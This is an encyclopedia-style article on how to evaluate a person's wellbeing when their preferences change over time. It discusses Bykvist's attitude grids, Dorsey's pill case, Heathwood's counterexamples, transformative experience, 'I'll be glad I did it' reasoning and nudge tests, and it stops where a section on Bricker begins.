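# Welfare evaluation when a person's preferences change over time

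## The problem of judging a life when preferences change

Many philosophers and economists hold that a person's wellbeing (economists usually say "welfare"), meaning how good their life or some part of it is for them, depends at least partly on whether they get what they prefer. A preference here is a person's ranking of one thing over another for its own sake. The approach is attractive because it uses people's own standards to judge their lives, rather than somebody else's. But people often come to want different things as they grow old, or after they have children, emigrate, convert or fall ill. Anyone who wants to judge such a life by the person's own preferences must first decide whether to use the earlier ones, the later ones, or some combination.

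A well-known example comes from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), quoted in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nagel imagines a person who now values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects in twenty years to value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel allows him two responses. He might be so sure his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight now. Or he might treat both sets of values as tastes, each a source of reasons, in which case he had better keep open some path to eventual respectability. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, considers the same life from youth and from old age. In youth you favour your adventurous life more than the quiet one you expect to lead later, but in old age you favour the quiet life more. The problem is to decide which period is better for you.

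The second example, from Bykvist (2007) in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, involves a choice. You are thinking of getting married, and you know how each option would change your preferences. If you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that yours falls short, and prefer to be single. If you stay single, your requirements will be less exacting and you will prefer to be married. In a friendlier version, a philosopher must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. He will be happier about his choice, but he cannot use his later approval to decide between the two lives, because he would approve of either one.

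### Why the standard has to be stable

One response is to judge periods of a life only relative to the preferences a person has at a given time. On this view, your youth was better than your old age relative to your youthful preferences but worse relative to your preferences in old age, and no further fact settles which was better. Bykvist objects that this leaves no answer to whether your life has been getting better or worse. Perhaps an old man can accept that, since his youth is over either way. It is a bigger problem for a person deciding whether to marry. Learning that marriage is better relative to the preferences they have while single, and worse relative to those they would have once married, doesn't help them because that conflict is the problem they started with.

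Judging a life by the preferences a person turns out to have doesn't help either. Bykvist points out that, on this rule, which life is best for you can depend on which life you lead. You would have to know what you were going to do before you could work out what you should do, and then you would have nothing left to deliberate about.

In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) arrives at the same demand by considering prudence, here meaning choosing what is best for oneself over one's whole life. Bricker describes a man who achieves all the goals he set in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust at pursuits he now considers vain. He lived prudently by his youthful preferences but wasted his life by his later ones. Bricker accepts neither verdict on its own, but observes that the man would have done even worse had he failed by both sets of preferences, so the earlier success must count for something.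 On this account, a theory of prudence needs a method for combining the rankings a person holds at different times into a single timeless one, even if the result matches no ranking the person ever had.

Only a theory that gives attitudes no role avoids the problem, so giving preferences a smaller role is not enough. Some philosophers hold that a life is good for you when it contains things of real worth and you also endorse them. Suppose that married life and single life have equal worth. If your preference breaks the tie, we still have to decide which of your changing preferences counts. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, notes that theories that list objective goods also face the problem if the list includes getting what one wants. Accounts of happiness as satisfaction with one's life, the subject of *Happiness in a Flux?* (2010),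 face it too, because a person might judge parenthood the better life after becoming a parent, and childlessness the better life after remaining childless.

### Which changes cause the trouble

Many changes in preference pose no problem for judging a life. A diner who switches from fish to steak on hearing that the fish has gone bad still wants a good dinner, and she now prefers the steak because she knows more about how to get one. The hard cases involve basic preferences, which a person does not hold for the sake of some further preference. News can change these too, which makes the two kinds of change a little harder to tell apart. On learning of a death in the family, a sociable person may lose all taste for company. The news has then changed what he wants, and it would be odd to say he had discovered that company was a poor means to something else.

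Basic preferences can also differ over time within one life, as in Nagel's case, or between two possible lives, as in the marriage case. Bykvist stipulates that your attitudes stay the same within each of those possible lives. In practice, the two kinds of difference occur together because people have preferences before the wedding, and their later preferences depend on whether it took place. The distinction still matters because the young man and the old man both exist, at different times, so a compromise between their preferences looks something like fairness. But only one of the married you and the single you will ever exist, and it is much less obvious why the other's preferences should matter.

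Philosophers often call the young man and the old man different "selves". The word means a person during a period of life in which their preferences stay the same. Using it does not imply that a human being is literally made up of several people.

### The attitude grid

Bykvist sets out cases like these in a grid. Each row shows who is judging, and each column shows what they are judging. Positive numbers represent favouring, negative numbers represent disfavouring, and zero represents neutrality. Numbers further from zero represent stronger attitudes. To favour something is to have a positive attitude to it considered by itself. You find the thought of it pleasant, you are inclined to bring it about, and it strikes you as good. A preference always compares two things, so it appears in the grid as a higher number in one cell than in another cell of the same row.

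Here is the case of youth and old age, with Bykvist's numbers:

| | Life in youth | Life in old age |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Judged in old age | 1 | 2 |

The exact figures do not matter much. Any numbers would fit the story so long as the young person gives youth the higher mark and the old person gives it to old age. For the marriage case the rows and columns stand for possible lives instead of times. Reading the first life in Bykvist's grid as the married one gives:

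| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged if married | −2 | 0 |
| Judged if single | 8 | 6 |

If you marry, you will dislike being married and feel neutral about being single. If you stay single, you will like being single well enough (6) but like the thought of being married more (8).

When we compare theories, the zero point will matter because it separates what you like from what you dislike, which a ranking doesn't do. If we add 10 to both numbers in the married row, you still prefer the single life, but you now like your marriage instead of disliking it. It will also matter that comparisons between rows require stronger assumptions than comparisons within a row. We only need to know that 4 is more than 1 to say that the young person prefers youth. To say that the young person favours youth more than the old person favours old age, we have to assume that the 4 and the 2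 are on a common scale, and not every theorist accepts that.

The grid alone does not settle any case, and adding up its numbers does not settle the marriage case, since both columns come to 6. Bykvist also simplifies the model by assuming that the periods last equally long, that the person is equally rational and informed throughout, and that every attitude in the grid is unconditional. The last assumption needs explaining because it keeps many conflicts out of the grid.

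### Preferences that lapse when the wanting stops

Bricker gives the example of a man in a restaurant who is about to order an enormous dinner and wants dessert to follow. He may not realise that he will no longer want dessert after the dinner. His earlier and later preferences don't conflict, despite appearances, if he now wants dessert only on the condition that he will still want it then. His appetite will be gone whether or not he gets dessert, so the choice is between getting dessert he doesn't want and going without it. Given his condition, he already prefers to go without, and his later self agrees.

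Parfit describes such desires as conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the Moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then. Many desires are conditional in this way when we want the satisfaction of having them fulfilled, since fulfilment gives no satisfaction once the desire has gone. Other desires are not conditional on their persistence. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed, while knowing that this desire will soon fade. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. Personal ideals are the more important exception. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, and wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy.

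A simple test is to ask the earlier self whether the later self should have the final say. The diner would presumably say yes. Bricker contrasts him with a writer who has lived for the fame his masterpiece would bring after his death, but loses all interest in that fame as he is dying. If asked in his youth whether this changed later self should decide about publication, the writer would have answered "definitely not!"

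In the marriage grid, the single person gives married life an 8, but would come to disfavour being married if they married. If their wish to marry depends on that wish lasting, the 8 has to be lowered. Once it drops below 6, both rows rank single life first and no longer conflict. Bykvist guesses that many people do see marriage this way. But someone who believes that matrimony is sacred, whatever the spouses come to feel about it, will keep the 8. Nagel's young man may also keep his preference, because if he thinks status and security are worthless, hearing that he will come to like them will hardly sway him. So the distinction probably resolves most conflicts over dinners and swims, but those that remain tend to concern faith, family and vocation, where people have ideals and much of their life is at stake.

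### Why better information may not help

The remaining conflicts might come from ignorance or muddled thinking. The economist John Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. By that standard, the married and the single person might want the same thing.

Bykvist doubts that anything guarantees this. What a person would want after learning all the facts still depends on their character, which the choice itself may change. Learning about one's future attitudes helps only if one wanted the thing on the condition that one would go on wanting it. For example, someone who believes that marriage is sacred can know that it will make him miserable and still favour it.

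A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who knows what is objectively valuable and cares about nothing else. Every self would then have the same ideal preferences. However, the objective values alone would determine which life is better, and the person's preferences would be, in Bykvist's phrase, an idle wheel. They could not break ties either, because an idealised judge would be indifferent between two equally valuable lives.

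Idealising a person's preferences cannot guarantee that their earlier and later selves will agree. Even if informed people rarely disagree with their earlier selves, this is a problem for a theory of wellbeing, because the theory needs a standard for the cases where they do.

### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask which life is "better" may be mixing up three questions: how well off a person is, what it is prudent for them to choose, and what someone else may do on their behalf. The marriage case raises the first two. Bykvist's 2007 paper is about which life would be better for you, and *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) is about which choice would be prudentially right.

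Philosophers disagree about whether knowing what would make a person best off settles what that person has most prudential reason to do. Dale Dorsey denies that prudence is indifferent between changing the world to fit one's desires and changing one's desires to fit the world, even when both would leave the person equally well off. If Dorsey is right, even a complete theory of wellbeing would not settle what people should choose. In reply, Heathwood defends the apparent truism that people always have most prudential reason to do whatever is most in their interest.

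The third question arises because other people, including governments, bring about many of the changes. Bykvist's examples include adoption and being "cured" of blindness. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards certain choices without forbidding the alternatives, proposed to test a nudge by whether it makes people better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) takes up a worry that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later raised about this test. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that transforms their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values have changed. Even if they are better off, and even if it would have been prudent to choose the experience unprompted, it would still be doubtful whether the government was entitled to arrange it.

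### The candidate standards

The main proposals differ over whose judgements in the grid should count. One uses the person's preferences before the choice changes them, and another uses the preferences the person ends up with. Bricker averages preferences over each possible life and then compares lives by their own standards. Bykvist judges each life only by the person's attitude to it while living it, and Richard Pettigrew takes a weighted average of past, present and future preferences. A more cautious rule, the multi-self Pareto criterion, counts one outcome as better for a person than another only if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other. This rule does not rank the outcomes in either of the grids above.

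## Judging by preferences held before the choice changes them

The marriage case is hard because each option supplies its own standard. One remedy is to judge both options by what the person wants before deciding whether to marry, since neither choice can change those earlier preferences. The person can use this standard while still deliberating. It also stops people from justifying almost any choice by making sure they would come to approve of it, which they could do if later approval were enough to make a life the right one to choose.

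### Sidgwick's formula

Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, described a formula of this kind. A person's future good is what they "would now desire and seek on the whole" if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and fully imagined what each would be like. This includes imagining how they would feel about each future at the time, but their present character stays the same, and the best future is the one they most want as they are today. To turn this into a measure of wellbeing, Heathwood suggests giving each future a score equal to the strength of the person's present desire for it.

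Bykvist's marriage grid has no row for a person who is still deciding, so we have to add one. Suppose this person now rates married life at 8 and single life at 6, as they would if they stayed single. On Sidgwick's formula they should marry, although they would come to rate their own marriage at −2. Foreseeing this might lower the 8, but if they still rate married life at 8 because they think marriage is sacred, the unhappy marriage is the better life according to the formula.

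A further difficulty is that the word "now" makes the formula's answer depend on when it is applied. If Nagel's young man applies it today, he may well find that his later years will go best if he spends them taking risks. In twenty years, he will apply it to the same years and get the opposite answer. It seems arbitrary to judge those years entirely by today's preferences when he already knows he won't have them then.

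### Faith and the pill

Dale Dorsey keeps the idea that a choice must not be judged by preferences it creates, but he gives present preferences no special authority. *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey 2018) starts from a problem for any theory on which getting what we prefer is good for us. If we would be as well off changing our preferences to fit the world as changing the world to fit our preferences, prudence should apparently be neutral between the two. Dorsey's main example against this neutrality is a pilot called Faith.

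Dorsey discusses the case of Faith, who is highly regarded in the Air Force and has long wanted to become an astronaut. She has the skill and the training, and only one set of tests remains. She can take the tests, or she can take a pill that would permanently change her values so that she would prefer to be a respected pilot who stays on Earth. Dorsey judges that taking the pill would be a mistake as far as Faith's own interests go. Bricker's "complacency pill" is a similar example.

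The difficulty of changing one's preferences cannot explain this judgement, because the pill is easy to take and certain to work. Counting only the preferences Faith would have if she were rational and fully informed cannot explain it either, since we can suppose that the pill changes those too. Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, because she would value being a pilot just as much as she would have valued being an astronaut. So if taking the pill is a mistake, the prudence of an act must depend on something besides how well off the person ends up.

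Dorsey proposes that reasons of prudence come from particular goods instead of from a person's overall level of wellbeing. At any time, a person has what Dorsey calls a prudential ordering, a ranked list of the things that would benefit them. If preferences determine what is good for us, the things we want most are at the top. Being an astronaut is on Faith's list. For simplicity, we can assume that being a pilot is not on it, and that only the pill would put it there.

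In the later book *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), Dorsey states the principle behind the verdict. A fact cannot count in favour of an act if it would be a reason only because the person performs that act. Life as a pilot would be on Faith's list only because she had taken the pill, so it gives her no reason to take it. In the 2018 paper, Dorsey calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning that reasons of prudence count neither for nor against it. Faith is imprudent in failing to become an astronaut.

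### Which past and future preferences count

On a first reading, Heathwood took Dorsey to mean that only the list a person has when they act gives them reasons, which would have put Dorsey close to Sidgwick. In fact Dorsey counts the lists from other times equally, including past ones, although other philosophers dispute whether past preferences matter at all. Here is when Faith has each preference:

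| | If she becomes an astronaut | If she takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to be an astronaut | Past, present and future | Past and present |
| Wants to be a pilot | Never | Future |

Suppose we counted every preference Faith has at any time. If she becomes an astronaut, she never wants to be a pilot, so she had no reason to take the pill. But if she takes it, she wants to be a pilot for many years, which outweighs her old ambition, so she had most reason to take it. Either choice would prove right once she made it, and this is the same circularity that made it useless to judge a life by the preferences a person turns out to have.

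Dorsey's principle avoids the circularity. On Heathwood's reconstruction, a preference counts only if the person has it whether or not they perform the act. Faith's past and present wish to be an astronaut meets this condition, but her possible wish to be a pilot doesn't.

Future preferences can also pass this test if the person will have them whatever he chooses. If Nagel's young man will grow to value security whatever he does, he already has reason to start saving. But if he would come to value it only by taking a job in a bank, the satisfaction he would then get from a secure life gives him no reason to take the job. This view is more plausible than Sidgwick's formula, which would let the young man ignore his old age merely because he doesn't yet care about the things he will want then.

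### Heathwood's reply

Heathwood finds Dorsey's judgement about Faith appealing but thinks it is mistaken. Even if it were correct, it would not show that the prudent choice can differ from the one that is best for a person's wellbeing. Faith now wants to be an astronaut more than she wants to take the pill and remain a pilot. Sidgwick's formula therefore implies that she would be better off as an astronaut, so choosing that life could be prudent for the ordinary reason that it is better for her.

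Heathwood then changes the example. Faith can become an astronaut now, or she can think about the decision a little longer. If she thinks longer, she will come to prefer being a pilot and will stay one. She already has all the relevant information and can fully imagine both lives, so the extra thought won't correct any error. Being a pilot will simply start to appeal to her. This choice has the same structure as the original one, because her preference for being a pilot still depends on what she does. Dorsey's principle implies that she would be making a mistake if she went on thinking. That is hard to believe, and many people would say she ought to take her time over such a big decision.

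Three things may explain why the original case seems so different. Heathwood suggests that most of us dislike the idea of a drug deciding our major life choices, which may colour our judgement. Faith has also wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, so anyone who gives weight to past desires can reach Dorsey's verdict without Dorsey's principle. Finally, being an astronaut looks like the greater achievement, but that should carry no weight in a theory that makes a person's good depend entirely on their own attitudes.

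The case of Riesen removes these distractions. Riesen has to paint his new house white or gray. The paints cost the same and last equally well, and he has never before had a preference about the color of a house. After imagining both, he prefers white. If he thought for longer he would prefer gray, and he will always be glad of whichever color he picks. Thinking longer would have no downside. If Dorsey's principle is right, Riesen should choose white now, and it would be a mistake to think longer and come to prefer gray. Heathwood finds this implausible, and so will most readers, because it doesn't matter whether he chooses white now or thinks longer and chooses gray.

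Riesen shows only that the principle can favour one of two equally good options. Heathwood's last case is more damaging, because one option is plainly better. Steven has major depression, and either of two drugs would cure him permanently. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. He doesn't now care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He should obviously take drug C. But he will prefer cold weather only if he takes it, so under Dorsey's principle, this preference can't count in the drug's favour.

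Heathwood concludes that, as far as prudence goes, changing your desires to fit the world is just as good as changing the world to fit your desires. Dorsey does not appear to have published a reply.

### Desires that the story leaves out

Perhaps we can explain the judgement about Faith without adopting the principle. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, argues that readers assume Faith has desires that the story never mentions. Most people want to keep the ambitions that make them who they are. They also tend to dislike artificial changes to their minds and want their lives to have meaning. The pill would frustrate such desires, so Faith would be worse off if she took it.

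Yu illustrates this with numbers. Faith's wish to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, as does the wish to be a pilot that would replace it. Her hidden wish to keep her ambition has a strength of 3. We can then add the strengths of the wishes she satisfies and subtract those of the wishes she frustrates:

| What the pill gives Faith | Becoming an astronaut | Taking the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wish to be a pilot | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
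| Also a wish of strength 3 to lose her old ambition | 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| Also a wish of strength 6 to lose her old ambition | 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

Yu accepts that prudence is neutral in the last row, though Faith might still owe it to herself to take her existing commitments seriously. Yu also accepts neutrality for a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could swap this desire for an equally strong one for vanilla. The child probably has no hidden desires about the flavor, so her case is very similar to Riesen's.

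These sums hold only if the pill leaves the hidden wish in place. A more thorough pill could remove that wish along with the ambition, and give Faith a wish of strength 3 to have changed. No wish would then be frustrated, and the pill would score 5 + 3 = 8, the same as becoming an astronaut. So Yu explains well why the pill repels us, but the explanation doesn't show that every such pill is imprudent. It also fits Heathwood's observation that the repulsion fades when the change comes from thinking longer, since few people object to having their minds changed that way.

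### Ordinary changes of mind

Judging a change by the preferences a person held before it may condemn changes that nobody regrets. In *The desire machine* (2024), Paul Forrester imagines a device that makes people want whatever actually happens, and considers it a problem for anyone who judges a change by the desires it produces. But Forrester finds that judging by earlier desires is no better. You are more likely to bring something about if you want it, so losing a desire is nearly always bad when judged by that same desire. On this reasoning, it would be a huge mistake for children to grow out of the desires they have at age five.

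Dorsey can answer most of this. Children's desires will change whatever they do, so the preferences they will have as adults already count. Changes that people bring on themselves by trying something new are harder to handle. Yu describes someone who likes Japanese food and has never eaten Burmese food, but would love it much more if they tried it. They seem to have some reason to try it. Dorsey could reply that they already want a delicious dinner, and Burmese food is a way to get one. Yu's other examples include a would-be violinist with no talent who would be happy as an engineer. Here too Dorsey can point to things the person wants in either career, such as self-respect and enough money to live on.

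A similar reply covers many cases of further reflection. If Faith already wants to follow whatever conclusion she reaches after careful thought, then thinking longer serves a preference she has in advance. Riesen may simply want a house in a colour he will like. Either white or gray could satisfy that wish, so it gives him no reason to stop thinking. As in the restaurant case, the principle allows the change if the earlier self would give the later self the final say. But this reply doesn't work for Steven, because Heathwood describes him as not caring whether he will like the climate he ends up in.

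A note in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* offers another possible answer. The philosopher David Sobel had asked about someone who idly wishes for something unattainable and could take a pill to want something attainable instead. Dorsey replies in part that a wish we would happily swap may not be one of our values at all, and so may not affect our wellbeing. On that view, Riesen's mild liking for white would not count. Dorsey also allows that overall wellbeing might itself provide reasons, though perhaps very weak ones. If so, Steven has a reason to take drug C, and nothing on his existing lists counts against it. Faith's two lives give her equal wellbeing, so her existing ambition can still decide between them.

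This mixed view handles the cases better than the strict principle does, but it counts preferences that the choice itself creates. Steven would be better off on drug C only because the drug would make him like the cold. Dorsey's version gives such preferences little weight, and it is not obvious why. Yu's clearest example is a man who badly wants to be taller. He can't grow, but he would be much better off if he could come to want the height he has. A very weak reason to change what he wants seems too little when the alternative is a lifetime of frustration.

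Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, like Dorsey, distinguishes changes that are coming anyway from changes we can control, but gives the opposite advice about the second kind. When you can shape your future values, you should choose so that you will value the life you end up with. Shogenji's example is a person who is equally drawn to life as a modestly successful musician and to a life of idle pleasure. They would grow to love the music and get bored with the idleness, so they should become a musician. On Dorsey's view, the boredom can count against idleness, because the person presumably already wants to avoid it, but the love of music they would develop cannot count in favour of a musical career.

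The principle also requires a default, meaning a fact about what the person will want if they don't interfere with their own preferences. Faith has one, since she will go on wanting to be an astronaut unless she takes the pill. The philosopher choosing between Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden may have none, because each option would produce its own preferences and neither counts as not interfering. Dorsey allows that there may be no fact about what someone will want in such a case, and thinks it sensible to say that what prudence requires is then indeterminate. The philosopher may still have a present preference that settles the choice. If not, the only preferences left to consult are those each life would produce.

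## Judging by the preferences a person ends up with

One clear advantage of later preferences over earlier ones is that the person who holds them has lived with the result. The philosopher who moves to Sweden will find out what life as a folk fiddler is like, which they could only guess at before. People often try to anticipate this hindsight when making a choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of someone choosing between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a job that pays less but leaves time for their family. If they realise they would be glad to have taken the job with more family time, that looks like a good reason to take it.

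An option passes this standard if the person would prefer it to the alternatives after choosing it. In the attitude grid, we look at the row for the life that the option leads to and check whether that life has the highest number in the row.

### What a person cannot know beforehand

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that the earlier self may sometimes be unable to judge at all. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they can learn only by having it. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is normally only epistemically transformative, while having a first child is transformative in both senses for most people.

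Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, observes that people ordinarily decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Under standard decision theory, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. But Paul thinks someone who has never had a child has no basis for assigning the values, and so can't do this calculation. Paul compares such a person to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who has learned all the physical facts about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she doesn't know what seeing it is like, so she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her. Paul concludes that it isn't rational to base a decision to have a child, or to stay childless, on what you think having a child would be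 like.

According to Paul, other people's reports don't show a would-be parent the value of having a child, and neither does babysitting, because looking after someone else's child is too different. Rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't need probabilities, but they still need values for the outcomes. A would-be parent might guess the right value, but only by luck.

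The conclusion applies only to decisions based on what the experience will be like, and people can decide on other grounds. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), recommends choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become.

Several philosophers have replied that we know more than Paul allows. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that a new experience usually resembles some familiar ones, and that we can often use the resemblance to estimate how desirable we would find it. Sharadin (2015) also thinks that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, adds that people tend to overestimate how much their choices will affect how they feel, and that other goods matter much more. These replies are fairly convincing, since decision theory can work with rough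 estimates.

But better forecasts would not tell us which preferences to use. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers to remain child-free, but has talked to enough parents to know that this preference would probably reverse if they adopted. They can predict their later preference quite well, but still need to decide whether it should count. Paul's vampire example raises the same doubt. All your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them. It seems risky to rely on their enthusiasm, because it comes from the preferences they have now that they are vampires, and your own later enthusiasm would too.

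### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman reconstructs the reasoning of people who rely on their future approval. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. If I choose this, I will later prefer to have chosen it, and my preference will be reasonable and not due to misleading evidence.
2. If I can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, I should have that preference now.
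3. So I should now prefer to choose this.
4. So I should choose it.

The first premise excludes some silly cases, such as a drug that makes people delighted with terrible decisions. Harman also points out that people can predict the later preference only if they have already decided what to choose, so at best the argument confirms a decision they have made.

The second premise, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires, is modeled on a principle about belief. If you know that you will reasonably believe something tomorrow, and will be at least as well informed then, perhaps you should treat your later self as an expert and believe it today. This makes some sense for beliefs because they are supposed to be true, and the truth doesn't change overnight. But Harman argues that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and that can change even if you learn nothing new about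 which option is better.

Harman discusses a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference would be entirely reasonable, even if the girl admitted that her life would have gone better had she waited. But at fourteen she has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason she would later have to be glad, and she ought to wait. In another of Harman's cases, parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Twenty years later, they love the person their child has become and don't wish for someone with a completely different character. Harman believes they should have chosen the implant anyway. Unlike her verdict on the fourteen-year-old, this one depends on the contested claim that being deaf is worse for the child.

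In both cases the later gladness comes from love for a particular person, but many changes of preference don't involve such love. Harman's closest example of such a change is someone who considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They don't mind being lazy and they like challenging authority, but the army would make them tough and respectful, and they would come to value these traits. Harman thinks it would be a mistake to enlist because of that future approval, but concedes that the mistake is harder to see. Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that the second premise might fail only where love is involved. Harman replied that if the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a restricted version of it.

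This reply seems a little hasty, because a recruit who comes to value discipline may have learned something about its worth, while the young mother has learned nothing about whether fourteen is a good age to have a child. But army life may simply have changed the recruit's tastes, and the recruit would probably feel equally approving in either case.

A philosopher who thinks that wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers can't accept Harman's diagnosis as it stands. Harman can say that the young mother's gladness is misleading because waiting would have been better for her, but a preference theorist has to explain why waiting would have been better using only the mother's preferences. As Harman notes, a desire theory would treat the satisfaction of her later desires as making the choice right, not merely as a sign that it is right. A preference theorist might therefore take the mother's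 gladness at face value, but she would have been just as glad if she had waited, which is a problem for this view.

### Glad either way, or sorry either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that child and be glad she waited. Both options pass the test, so the test doesn't favor either one. The same is true of the Oxford philosopher's choice. Harman rejects the suggestion that neither option can therefore be wrong, because it would still be unreasonable for a fourteen-year-old to conceive.

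Choosing whatever would make you most glad doesn't work either. Harman imagines a mother of four who has a happy career and family life but is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. She will be mildly glad of her prudence if she doesn't have another child, but if she does, she will love the child so much that she can't bear the thought of life without them. She would therefore be far gladder after making the worse decision.

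In the marriage case both options fail, since you would end up preferring whichever life you didn't choose. Harman mentions a rule discussed by Frank Arntzenius, which says roughly that you should never do anything you will regret. Here it forbids both marrying and staying single, which are your only options. Comparing the size of the regrets doesn't help, because the gap is 2 in each row of the marriage grid. Yet the two lives hardly seem equal, since the married person dislikes their life and the single person likes theirs, and a test that only compares numbers within a row misses this difference.

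A more modest principle would apply only when hindsight points the same way whatever you do. If you would be glad to have done something, and would regret not having done it, then you should do it. None of Harman's main cases refutes this principle, and Harman leaves open whether it has exceptions. Pettigrew's case of the "Unhappy Parent" looks like one. These are the values that a person considering adoption gives to each life:

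| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding, and later if child-free | 120 | 128 |
| Later if a parent | 8 | 12 |

This person always prefers being a parent. But if they adopt, they will value their life very little, and the child-free alternative even less. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret. Dorsey's ban on preferences that depend on the choice doesn't exclude the preference for parenthood, because the person will have it either way. But Pettigrew's verdict assumes that the 12 and the 120 are on a common scale. Without that assumption, the numbers are no reason to think adoption would be a mistake.

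### Nudges that produce their own approval

Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges also relies on hindsight. It allows a nudge if the person would be glad of it afterwards, so Pettigrew calls it a third-person version of "I'll be glad I did it". Nobody has to ask the person, because the test concerns what they would say given all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought.

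Sunstein (2017) argues in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the test works well in many ordinary cases. A man with heart disease wants to take his medication but forgets, and is grateful when his doctor texts him reminders. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit succeeds after seeing graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Both wanted the result before the nudge and are pleased with it afterwards. Sunstein also asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden (2018) objects that very little is needed to answer yes, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are a classic nudge.

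The test has a problem when the nudge changes what people value. Suppose the government nudges Pettigrew's contented child-free person into adopting. They bond with the child, their preferences reverse, and they are glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Paul and Sunstein raised this worry in 2019. Requiring the judge to be well informed and clear-headed doesn't solve the problem, because loving your child isn't an error that better reasoning would correct.

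Pettigrew considers asking people both before and after a nudge whether they approve of it. That would rule out this nudge, since the person would have objected beforehand. But the Unhappy Parent would approve both times, which is why Pettigrew's replacement test uses a weighted average of a person's values at different times.

A nudge can also create a preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, an employer automatically enrols a woman in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have liked that one instead. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, make the same point about transformative choices, where people might be happy with either outcome, so the test doesn't select one.

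Sunstein accepts that someone must then look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The test can still rule out some nudges. If a cafeteria puts the salads in front and a customer picks one but dislikes it, the nudge has failed. Sunstein can consistently go beyond people's judgements because he treats them as a good but imperfect guide to their welfare. A preference theorist has less room to do so, because inquiring into welfare requires a standard of welfare, and the changing preferences were supposed to provide that standard.

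Sugden doubts that approval after a nudge is stable. Sunstein describes a patient who will follow his doctor's advice about an operation, and be happy with his decision, whether the doctor stresses the risks of having it or of not having it. Sugden imagines this patient agreeing to the operation and then, just before surgery, reading a medical website that presents the choice the other way. He may now wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on how somebody last described the options, the doctor can't use it to choose between descriptions. The same problem could affect any scheme that relies on later approval, including training AI systems on users' retrospective ratings.

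### When hindsight is good evidence

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad you did something is usually a good reason to believe you should do it. When deciding between working on a paper and going to a movie, Harman expected to be glad to have worked, and took this as a sign that working was the better choice. This reasoning is sound because the benefits of getting the work done explain both why Harman should do it and why Harman would be glad afterwards, so the gladness is evidence of the benefits rather than their source.

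A person's later approval of a change loses its force as evidence that the change was good for them when something else explains the approval. Harman's examples of such explanations include unreasonable attitudes, misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. So it helps to ask why the later self would approve. Sunstein mentions a man who enjoyed talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings persuaded him to stop, and who now can't imagine why anyone would do it. If he always wanted to avoid a crash and had underestimated the danger, his approval is good evidence that the warnings helped him. If the warnings only gave him a horror of phones, his approval is much weaker evidence.

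Parts of a person's hindsight can also be useful on their own. A parent's overall verdict on parenthood may depend heavily on love for their child. But they can still tell a childless friend how little they slept and what happened to their career, and the friend can weigh those facts by their own preferences.

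## Bricker: averaging preferences over a life and comparing lives by their own standards

Bricker counts a person's preferences at every moment from birth to death, rather than letting one moment's preferences set the standard. The theory first averages these preferences within each possible life, then compares the lives.

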